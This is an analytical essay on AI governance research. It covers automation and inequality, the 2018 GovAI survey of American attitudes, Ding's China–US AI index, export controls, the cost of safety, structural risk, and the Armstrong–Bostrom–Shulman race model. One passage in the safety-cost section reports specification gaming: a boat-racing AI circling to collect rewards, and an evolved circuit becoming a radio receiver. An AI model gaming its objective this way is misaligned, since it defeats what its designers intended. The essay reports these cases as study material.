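The agenda argues that AI increases inequality through its effects on markets and jobs. Digital products cost little to copy, so a few firms tend to take most of a market, and AI increases the range of products that firms can digitise. AI also replaces middle-class jobs, and the new jobs tend to pay less. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, was already shrinking, and Dafoe expected AI to shrink it further. Because capital is more unequally distributed than earnings, this shift increases inequality.

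The last step is simple arithmetic. If L is the labour share, w is the richest tenth's share of all wages, and k is its share of all income from capital:

richest tenth's share of income = L × w + (1 − L) × k

Suppose the richest tenth earns 30 per cent of wages and 60 per cent of capital income. If labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 40 per cent, the richest tenth's share rises from 42 to 48 per cent and everyone else's falls from 58 to 52 per cent. The rest of the population would still be better off in absolute terms if AI raised total income by more than about 12 per cent.

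Dafoe expected the dominant AI firms, and the inequality associated with them, to become targets of demands for redistribution. He cited three studies as signs that automation may already be affecting politics. Thewissen and Rueda used surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012 and found that people in more automatable jobs favoured redistribution more strongly. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that people more exposed to automation in 15 European democracies supported nationalist and radical-right parties more strongly. In the United States, Frey, Berger and Chen found that districts more exposed to automation gave more support to Donald Trump in 2016.

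All three findings are correlations, and they point to different political outcomes. A voter who wants higher benefits and one who wants fewer immigrants may both be reacting to the risk of losing their jobs, but they may not support the same government. The American result also comes from comparing districts, so it can't show that the workers at risk were the ones who voted for Trump.

Baobao Zhang, one of the first cohort, tested part of the argument with three experiments, which the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarises. Making people more aware of automation did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger threat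 to jobs. *Misattributed blame*, a study of attitudes to globalisation, makes the related argument that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause and then demand policies that do little for them. Zhang's results suggest that lack of information is not the only reason they do so.

Later research disagrees about whether fear of automation increases support for redistribution. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment in which this fear led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) distinguished between compensating workers and holding back the technology. It found little sign that people at risk, or people who worried about technology, wanted more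 compensation, but those who worried were more likely to want innovation slowed down.

It is also doubtful that redistribution would calm people. *What is Work For?* (2026) starts from earlier evidence that generous welfare did not seem to soften the political backlash against disruptive technology, and examines whether this is because work gives people meaning and status. If so, a government that replaced lost wages would still face angry voters. The link from inequality to redistributive politics is therefore the weakest part of Dafoe's argument.

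The jobs now in question also differ from those in the older studies. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. The report found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and treats AI only as a possible cause. Two of Dafoe's three voting studies concerned industrial robots, so they are a poor guide to how graduates who can't find a first office job will vote.

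### Sputnik and the survey of 2018

Public opinion sometimes makes a government change a policy it would rather keep. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress. President Eisenhower's administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the launch was unimportant. But within months Sputnik had changed American technology policy, and the government had founded the military research agency ARPA, now DARPA. Dafoe uses this case to argue that public opinion does not simply reflect what elites want. He suggests that researchers ask people about hypothetical scenarios and study people who have already experienced something that might later affect everyone, such as job losses or a new form of surveillance.

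Zhang and Dafoe ran the first cohort's main survey, which GovAI published in full in 2019. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 and selected 2,000 whose gender, age, race and education matched the population. It then weighted the answers, partly by how people had voted in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance so that they could not search the data for striking results. They wanted breadth more than depth and called the findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

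Respondents read a short definition of AI with five examples of its use, and then said whether they supported its development. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41 per cent supported it and 22 per cent opposed it, while 28 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent did not know. The groups differed widely:

| More supportive group | Support | Less supportive group | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
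| Four-year college degree | 57% | High school or less | 29% |
| Household income above $100,000 | 59% | Household income below $30,000 | 33% |
| Programming experience | 58% | No programming experience | 31% |
| Men | 47% | Women | 35% |

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic about AI. This would fit the argument about jobs, but the survey can't rule out other explanations, such as a more general distrust of technology.

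About 82 per cent agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management", and 6 per cent disagreed. In the European Union, 88 per cent agreed with nearly the same statement in 2017. Advocates of regulation often cite the figure, but the question mentions no drawbacks of such management, and few people would deny that a powerful technology should be managed carefully. Zhang later compared attitudes to facial recognition, social media algorithms and autonomous weapons, and found no such agreement about how to regulate them.

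Respondents also rated the importance of 13 problems for governments and companies to manage, with each person seeing five. The share who answered "very important" ranged only from about 53 to 64 per cent. Data privacy ranked highest, and a critical failure of AI systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity ranked lowest. Zhang and Dafoe think people marked down problems that seemed unlikely. Answers varied much more by age than by problem, with 85 per cent of people over 73 calling the problems very important, compared with 40 per cent of those under 38. The answers may therefore reflect how worried people are in general more than their priorities.

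The American public did not trust any institution very much to manage AI. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concentrates on this part of the survey. About half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and the military to develop AI, the highest figures for any institution. For managing AI, 41 per cent trusted technology companies and only 26 per cent the federal government. Facebook was the least trusted both to develop AI and to manage it. A government that responded to the demand for careful management would thus have had to win over people who doubted that it could manage AI.

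Survey respondents also estimated the chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person by various dates. GovAI reports median estimates of 54 per cent by 2028, 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068. The public's 50 per cent date was 2026 when calculated with the method that Grace and colleagues had used for AI researchers. The researchers' date was 2061, although they were considering a harder target.

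The figure of 54 per cent results partly from how the team handled missing answers. Respondents chose from ranges, so none of them could answer 54 per cent exactly. About 13 per cent said they did not know, and the team assigned them the overall average, according to GovAI's account of the method. Among those who gave an estimate, the median answer was the middle option, a chance of 40 to 60 per cent. Many people probably choose the middle of a scale when they are unsure. The same respondents' answers about global risks implied that around eight of 15 disasters, each affecting at least a tenth of humanity, would happen within ten years.

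Thirty-four per cent of respondents expected machines at this level to have a bad effect on humanity, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", while 26 per cent expected a good effect. Thirty-one per cent supported building such machines and 27 per cent were opposed.

On relations with China, roughly half of respondents agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and roughly half agreed that it should work hard to cooperate. People's answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Reading about the risks of an arms race somewhat reduced support for military investment, but neither a nationalist message nor an appeal to common humanity had a clear effect.

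### What one survey can show

A survey from one month can't show whether opinion is changing, or what would change it. It might not have predicted a reaction like the one to Sputnik, because that reaction followed an event. Zhang and Dafoe could trace only one attitude over time. Between 1983 and 2003, the National Science Foundation asked eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. When the team asked about "automation and AI" in 2018, agreement was 12 points lower than in 2003, and "don't know" was 18 points higher. The difference could reflect a real change in opinion, the new wording, or the switch from telephone to online surveys.

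People's idea of AI has also changed. In 2018 most respondents recognised virtual assistants and driverless cars as AI, but only 36 per cent thought Google Search used it, and 29 per cent thought Google Translate did. Repeating the same questions today would measure attitudes to a different technology. Opinion also varies by country. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed surveys from around the world and found more trust in AI in East Asia, so the American figures are little help in predicting public pressure in China.

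UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Zhang and Anil Menon showed people forecasts that put the arrival of transformative AI anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their own jobs, but hardly changed when they expected job losses or how much they supported policies such as retraining. Similarly, people in the 2018 survey were no more pessimistic about jobs over 50 years than over 10. In both cases, beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive seem only loosely connected to beliefs about work. If so, a forecast is unlikely to cause a Sputnik moment, although mass unemployment still might.

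### Whether short timelines put researchers off

Dafoe wrote that the questions in this topic were "generally less relevant to short timelines", for example if artificial general intelligence came within ten years. This might have discouraged the researchers who took extreme risks most seriously, but the record does not suggest that it did so on a large scale. YouGov had finished its interviews two months before version 1.0 of the agenda came out, and the survey became the only "major report" on the list of work in GovAI's annual report for 2019. The list also includes the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI developers promise in advance to share any extremely large profits. The group's attention to the six factors was nevertheless uneven:

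| Factor | Work by the first cohort |
|---|---|
| Control of wealth | Zhang's experiments on automation; the Windfall Clause; Tucker and colleagues on which firms gain from data efficiency |
| Surveillance | Garfinkel's review of cryptography; survey questions on privacy and surveillance |
| Repression | Survey questions on autonomous weapons, but no listed study of how they might help a dictator |
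| Persuasion | Shevlane and Dafoe on publishing systems that write fake news, but no listed experiment on persuasion |
| Personal advisers | No listed study |
| Collective action | No listed study in 2019; some related ideas in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* |

The available methods explain this pattern better than Dafoe's remark, which applied to the whole topic and so can't explain differences within it. A polling firm could question 2,000 people in nine days, but nobody could observe a dictator with an autonomous army or test a personal adviser that did not exist. The remark may still have led some people who expected AI soon to choose safety or international security instead, but a list of publications doesn't include studies that nobody started.

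The remark is only partly convincing. It makes sense for the argument about jobs, since automation may take decades to lower the labour share, change how people vote and bring in a different government. Repression and persuasion could work much faster, because a government can use a new system as soon as it has one. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, the character of the governments already in office matters more, since citizens will have little time to replace them.

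## Studying national competition and state control of AI

Governments also compete with one another over AI, a subject Dafoe splits between two topics. International political economy covers how countries will compete for the wealth that AI produces. International security includes the question of when a state might take control of AI research. Dafoe thinks the economic questions matter most while AI offers no strategic military benefit. Once it does, he expects security concerns to dominate economic ones, or at least to shape them heavily.

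### Why governments want AI firms of their own

AI firms seem to enjoy large returns to scale, meaning that their costs per user fall or their products improve as they grow. Suppose a service costs $100 million to build and $1 a year to run for each user. In its first year it costs $101 per user with a million users, and $2 with 100 million. The larger firm also collects more data, which improves its product and attracts still more users. Firms also gain from locating near one another, because engineers and investors gather in the same places. Economists call this agglomeration, and Silicon Valley is the usual example. If both patterns continue, a few firms in a few places may capture most of the value from AI services.

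Countries without such firms worry about missing the most rewarding part of the industry. Strategic-trade theory explains why they might subsidise a national champion. Suppose a market has room for only one profitable firm. A firm alone in the market earns $100 million, but if a foreign rival also enters, each loses $5 million. If a government promises its own firm $10 million for entering, that firm will make money either way. The rival foresees this and stays out, so the country gains $100 million in profit for a $10 million subsidy. But if both governments make the promise, both firms enter, and each country subsidises a loss-making business.

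Dafoe thought such reasoning could lead to "AI nationalism", in which countries spend heavily to develop AI and keep it at home. He wrote that governments were already looking for ways to capture more of the profits, citing the European Union's rulings against Apple and Google and China's exclusion of Google and Facebook. It was less clear that a smaller country could keep what it paid for. Canada had a national AI strategy, but its researchers might still move to Silicon Valley. But DeepMind had recently opened two offices in Canada, which suggested that some well-informed people thought it worth investing outside the main AI hubs.

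A government that regards its AI companies as strategic may also hesitate to break them up, even if they overcharge its own citizens. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked with GovAI, studied this question by looking for past American antitrust cases in which national security played a part.

Similarly, AI companies may leave a country that taxes them to retrain workers or redistribute wealth. Suppose a company makes $10 billion in profit in a country that taxes profits at 30 per cent, which brings in $3 billion. A neighbour that now collects nothing from the company could offer a rate of 20 per cent and gain $2 billion. The first country would then do better to cut its rate to 19 per cent than to lose the company, and the neighbour would have reason to cut again. Dafoe asks whether countries could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to avoid this race to the bottom. He also asks whether the race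 would happen, since some AI assets may be hard to move. Data centres and customers, for example, are harder to move abroad than patents.

### An index of Chinese and American AI

Dafoe wanted to know how much China gains from its large economy, its access to citizens' data and its power to exclude competitors. Jeffrey Ding, one of the first cohort, had published a study of China's position, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), five months before version 1.0 of the agenda. Using his own translations of Chinese texts, he argued that ministries, firms and laboratories were all pursuing their own interests, and that local governments and companies had been making AI plans before the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national one in July 2017. He disagreed with the many Western commentators who treated the national plan as the master plan of a state with a single aim. He judged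 that economic benefit was the main immediate motive, while Chinese writing on military AI was still largely speculative.

Ding also built an "AI Potential Index" to test the claim that China was winning an AI arms race. He chose four drivers of AI development and found one or more measures of each. He expressed each measure as a share of the world total, averaged the shares within each driver, and gave the four drivers equal weight in the index.

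| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding of firms making reprogrammable chips | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9% | 41.1% |
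| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

The press simplified the result, as in Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018). The scores are shares of a world total and partly reflect how many phones and companies a country has, so they don't show that Chinese systems worked half as well as American ones. Ding called the index a first cut and thought the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers.

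The equal weights are a guess. Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese company Baidu, believed that data would matter most and that China's lead there would outweigh its weaknesses. The index makes it possible to work out how much more data would have to matter. If data counts w times as much as each of the other drivers, the two countries are level when:

20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

This gives a w of about 5.2. Ding wrote "over four times", which is correct but understates what his method implies. China would draw level only if data had nearly two-thirds of the total weight, so anyone who agrees with Lu must assume something quite strong about the importance of data.

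Some of the measures also depend on a few firms or a single year. An eighth of each country's score depends on the funds raised by four chip firms, two in each country, although leaving them out changes neither score by more than a point. The year chosen for start-up funding makes a bigger difference. China received 48 per cent of the world total in 2017 but only 11.3 per cent in 2016, and with the 2016 figure its score would be 14.

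A deeper problem is that an average lets strength in one driver make up for weakness in another. The agenda's formula for bottlenecks instead assumes that the scarcest input sets the limit. On that assumption, China would score 5.8, limited by its hardware, and the United States 5.5, limited by its data, so the American lead would disappear. This rule is probably too harsh on the United States, whose companies collect data from users all over the world. But the choice between the two rules matters more than any individual figure, and Ding had no evidence to base it on.

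By 2026, China and the United States were much closer in model quality than in investment. China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) summarises Stanford's annual AI Index. In March 2026 the best Chinese model was 2.7 per cent behind the best American one on Arena, where people compare models' answers. American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's, although Chinese state funds make the comparison uncertain. A country can evidently come close to the frontier with far less of one of Ding's drivers than the leader has.

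An article in the China Leadership Monitor criticises assessments of China for focusing on which country will make the next breakthrough. It argues that because AI is a general purpose technology, how widely a country can spread it through its economy matters more. None of Ding's measures captures this, because they count the people and firms that produce AI but not the factories and hospitals that might use it.

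### What makes an asset strategic

Governments give money and attention to whatever they call strategic, but seldom define the word. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a test. An asset is strategic if it creates important externalities that affect rival nations differently, so that firms and individual branches of the armed forces, left to themselves, won't do what is best for the country. They wrote this as a formula:

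strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military value. The externality is the benefit or harm that decision-makers don't take into account. Nationalisation is how far the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals. The term doesn't refer to state ownership here.

Since the factors multiply, a low value for any of them makes the product low. Armies need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the externality is close to zero. Basic medical research is important and benefits many people who don't pay for it, but rivals benefit too, so nationalisation is low.

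Oil scores highly on all three. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill had to decide whether to convert the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would make ships faster and let them travel further, so its importance was high. It would also improve the whole fleet, a benefit that no single part of the navy would fully take into account. But British mines produced plenty of coal, while oil came from distant countries, and an enemy could cut off the supply. That would hurt Britain and help its enemy, so nationalisation was high as well. Japan later suffered this kind of harm. It depended on the United States for 80 per cent of its oil, and the American embargo of 1941 had devastating effects on its forces.

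Calling oil strategic did not settle what Britain should do, because one externality was a reason to convert the ships and the other was a reason to keep burning coal. The three factors also have no units, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation.

Ding and Dafoe used it to examine American fears of Japanese technology in the 1980s. In 1986 the United States treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. For many standard tools, however, the United States was not dangerously dependent on Japan, and the limits held back new European suppliers that were reducing its dependence. Defence planners also missed a real weakness. When the clothing company Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing, it turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets. The planners had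 ranked technologies by their military importance and had no good way of measuring dependence on a single supplier.

Ding and Dafoe offer the case as an illustration, not proof. Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine-tool industry, so the United States might have been safe whatever it did. A vital supplier is also much easier to recognise after it has nearly closed.

They think AI is strategic mainly in the way electricity and railways were. Its benefits spread through the whole economy, so private investors capture only part of them and tend to invest too little. They think policymakers were focusing too much on dependence on foreign suppliers, especially of chips.

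### Past attempts to control technology

In 2018 researchers still published most basic AI research openly. Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a military or economic asset that a country should keep for itself. He asked how likely this securitization was before AI became transformative, what legal tools a state could use, and how companies and researchers would respond. He saw an argument for some secrecy, because a close race may be more dangerous than one with a clear leader, and secrecy can help a leader stay ahead. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a system is safe.

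He also asked what researchers could learn from earlier attempts to control a technology. Leung (2019) took up this question in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, which compared AI with three technologies that had broad uses, great economic value and clear relevance to national security. She followed the American government, firms and researchers through three phases, in which a technology first emerges, then becomes commercial and spreads, and finally comes under the control of a few large firms that clash with the state.

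| Technology | Early control | How control shifted | The state's later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | The state, which paid for most development during the Cold War | Firms took over launches and much of the innovation | Strong, as a major customer and regulator |
| Biotechnology | Research laboratories, with public funding | Firms' research spending far exceeded the state's after a 1980 court ruling allowed patents on modified organisms | Regulates products and pays for defence against biological attack |
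| Cryptography | The National Security Agency (NSA), until independent researchers appeared in the 1970s | Firms built products and sold them around the world | Weaker in public, with help from some firms in private |

In Leung's model, the state pays for early research because it can accept more risk than private investors. Firms take over the funding once they can see a profit, and they become better than the state at innovation. The state then depends on them for new technology but becomes more willing to restrict them by law, particularly when they want to sell abroad.

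Disputes over export controls had opposite outcomes in two of her cases. In the 1990s, the satellite makers Loral and Hughes wanted to sell abroad but gave way when the government resisted. In the same decade, firms that sold encryption won looser export rules. The outcomes differed partly because many space companies could not have survived without government orders. The encryption market was increasingly global and open-source, so foreign customers who could not buy an American product could find another.

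The NSA had even less success in stopping researchers from publishing, though many agreed to let it review their papers first. Leung also found that some firms co-operated quietly while others fought in public. One security company reportedly accepted $10 million to make a weak random-number generator the default in its products. The public disputes are therefore a poor guide to how much influence the state had.

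Cryptography fits poorly with Dafoe's expectation that security concerns will outweigh economic ones. Few technologies have mattered more to intelligence agencies, yet commercial interests prevailed in the dispute over exports. Aerospace fits his expectation much better.

Leung concluded that strategic general purpose technologies follow a "somewhat predictable" pattern. Three cases can't establish this, especially since she refined the model while studying them, so its fit with them is not an independent test. The model also fits some cases better than others, with only one of its four conflicts appearing in aerospace and three in cryptography. All her cases come from the United States. She considered nuclear technology, which governments have controlled most tightly, but left it out largely because it has few uses. Her cases are good evidence that a state can lose control of a technology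 it once dominated, and they suggest conditions that make this more likely, but they can't show how likely it is to happen with AI.

Leung nevertheless made predictions that people can now check. She expected AI firms to face tighter laws and more pressure to serve national defence, and researchers to lose political influence, even though employee protests at AI companies were then in the news. She also expected the state to become more willing and able to control the spread of AI, including through export controls.

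### Export controls on chips

American companies held about half the world market for the equipment that makes chips. The United States could hold back Chinese military AI by blocking sales of this equipment to China. But Ding and Dafoe pointed out that these companies needed foreign sales to stay ahead, and that European and Japanese competitors could take the business they gave up. Jade Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Dafoe had already argued in a 2019 article that export controls were a poor tool for governing AI.

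In October 2022 the United States nevertheless restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands, where the main competing equipment makers are based, introduced their own restrictions in 2023. Their restrictions partly addressed the objection about lost sales, which is strongest when one country acts alone.

It is harder to tell what the controls have achieved. The small gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 doesn't prove that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have taken the lead without them. The controls may also affect how many people a company can serve more than how good its best model is. Over a longer period, they give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. When Ding wrote in 2018, China produced less than 13 per cent of the integrated circuits it needed.

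Leung's cases suggest why chips are a more promising target for state control than algorithms. Advanced chips, like satellites, are physical goods from a few manufacturers that a government can identify, while published algorithms, like encryption, can be copied by anyone with a computer.

### Securitization in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced released models. The company restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models and disclaimed any licence requirement. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

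The order fits Leung's prediction, including the choice of tool. It also shows the limits of comparing algorithms to encryption. People use models like Anthropic's through the company's own computers, so the company can withdraw them in a day, but a government can't have a model withdrawn once its weights are on thousands of other people's machines.

The NSA's old dispute with cryptographers has also returned in a new form. In a joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had discovered and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had already told the government about the weaknesses. In the 1970s the agency had to persuade independent researchers to show it their papers before publication. This time the companies limited access themselves, although the press reported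 that the agency had also asked them to pause the research. This is not a state takeover, since the companies still own their models and sell them to the public. But Dafoe asked which tools a government could use to close AI research, and not how much a company might close without an order.

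## Estimating the cost of safety and modelling AI races

Whether competition leaves developers enough time for safety depends partly on the cost of safety. Dafoe places that cost in the technical landscape (topic 3) and races in AI politics (topic 6). By "race dynamics" he means the pressure to give up safety or other values when being ahead brings large gains. Modelling a race requires an assumption about how much faster a developer can go by skipping safety work.

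### What safety might cost

Dafoe wanted to know the "safety production function", which relates what developers put into safety to how safe the system becomes. One could write it like this:

safety = g(compute, money, talent, evaluation time, limits on the system, norms and institutions)

To make a system safer, developers might limit its speed, generality or physical capabilities. Safety measures also include norms and institutions that encourage people to report risks. Developers can do early safety work alongside other development, but some safety work may have to wait until the system is finished, when a rival may be about to release its own.

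More capable AI won't necessarily be easier to make safe. Some accidents happen because a system is "too dumb". In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades and briefly wiped a trillion dollars off American markets, until automatic safety mechanisms stopped them. Others happen because a system is "too clever" and finds a solution nobody intended. An AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to collect rewards by driving in circles. An algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Dafoe expected progress to reduce some accidents of the first kind but cause more of the second.

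He sorted people's views of the cost into a rough scale. The last column applies the scale to a system that costs $1 billion to develop.

| View | Cost of safety, relative to development | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 1–10% | $10–100 million |
| Medium | About 10–100% | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Hard or nearly impossible | More than 100%, perhaps much more | Over $1 billion |

A further option is that nobody knows. People who hold the "hard" view compare the task to landing on the moon without ever having done a test launch. In the medium range, developers could pay for safety but might choose not to, so Dafoe distinguishes four views about their incentives:

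- Incentives are already good enough. Companies don't want their bridges to fall down or their power stations to melt down.
- Incentives will become good enough after a few accidents, because customers, courts and regulators will react. This assumes that accidents people can recover from come before one they can't.
- Incentives will never be quite right, but people will muddle through, as they have with nuclear weapons.
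- Profit, power, overconfidence and disagreement about what is safe will work strongly against caution. This is most likely if reckless development produces no warning accidents, and if a moderate amount of extra work makes the difference between safety and disaster.

The percentages are guesses, and Dafoe gives no measurements to support them. He allows for costs in both time and money, and in a race time may be scarcer. A 10 per cent time cost adds about five weeks to a year-long project. A rich company can easily pay its safety staff for five more weeks, but the delay could let a rival release first.

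How hard AI is to govern then depends on how much performance developers must give up for safety, and on how strongly their profits or power depend on performance. Roughly:

cost of caution = performance given up × value of each unit of performance

Suppose two companies share a $10 billion market equally, and safety measures make one company's product 2 per cent worse. If that company loses 2 per cent of its sales, the measures cost it $100 million. If every customer buys the better product, the same measures cost it $5 billion. Dafoe thinks the world can manage without "radical institutional innovation" if trade-offs between safety and performance are mild and small differences in performance matter little. Ordinary regulation may not be enough if the trade-offs are steep and the leader takes nearly everything.

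### Accidents, misuse and structure

Most safety research in 2018 concerned accident risk, where a particular system does something its designers did not want. Dafoe thought researchers were neglecting what he called systemic risk, which arises from how many actors compete and cooperate. Nuclear war, one of his four catastrophes, could start without any accident or misuse if AI changed the military balance before states had developed new norms.

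Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) developed this idea under the name of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the system that failed or the person who abused it, which is only the last step before the harm. They compared this with asking what set off an avalanche instead of why the slope was so steep. Their historical example was the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to turn a crisis into a world war even though the trains worked as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

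Self-driving cars can cause deaths in all three ways:

| Perspective | How people die | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The software fails to recognise a pedestrian | Better engineering and testing |
| Misuse | Terrorists hack thousands of cars at once | Security and limits on access |
| Structure | A company weakens its safety features to keep up with rivals | Regulation and legal liability for every company |

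The structural case comes from a crash in early 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

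Governments can change such incentives at home through regulators and courts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the problem was much harder to solve between countries, which have no common authority. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to give weapons more autonomy only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the machines' speed.

The three labels work badly as separate categories. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Whittlestone, makes this point about the Uber crash, which involved both poor judgement and bad incentives. The post argues that structure is best understood as a perspective on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. Readers of another post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, discussed negligence, which seems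 to fall between accident and misuse because the developer intends no harm but should have known better.

The Uber crash is also a weaker example of structure than the railways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the risk much the same, but if the engineers had left the brake on, this pedestrian would probably have lived. The next team under the same pressure might still have turned it off, though, and better engineers can't solve that part of the problem.

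### A race with two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of the Future of Humanity Institute, modelled such pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), four years before Dafoe drafted the agenda. In their model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

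A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team has to choose less than s − D to overtake it. Winning is therefore worth at most about s − D to that team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. The team has no reason to overtake as long as:

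(1 − e) × s ≥ s − D

This simplifies to:

s ≤ D ÷ e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more, without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The other team could win only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which would give it a payoff of 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can be completely safe, because overtaking it and letting it win are then both worth 0.5 to the other team.

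Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but hardly explain it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later derived it as a special case of a more general model (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023). They also worked out the laggard's safety level, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. In the first example that level is 0.2, which gives the two teams equal scores, so the leader would fall behind if it were any more careful.

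The model is more useful for comparing races than for estimating the danger of any one of them, so the 60 per cent figure is not a forecast. In the model, disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, and a team can trade one unit of safety for exactly one unit of performance.

### More teams and more information

In the model, the cost of safety depends on the range of the teams' capabilities. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and a team that abandons all precautions gains one point. If μ is 5, that point usually doesn't make up for lower capability, but if μ is 0.1, it outweighs any difference in capability. A high μ corresponds to Dafoe's mild trade-off between safety and performance, and a low μ to a steep one.

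The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to five races. It shows the chance of disaster in each, as estimated before anyone knows how capable the teams will be.

| μ | Enmity | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
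| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a higher μ, which means skill matters more, make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. When μ is 1, the average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. But more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

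Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how information affects safety. Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, as the table's first row and the paper's discussion show. The conclusion in the abstract, that danger rises the more teams know about one another, is therefore too simple.

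Emery-Xu and colleagues found a further reason for doubt. In the older model, the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. They gave each of two states a chance of winning that depends on its lead in performance, d, and on a number m that they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

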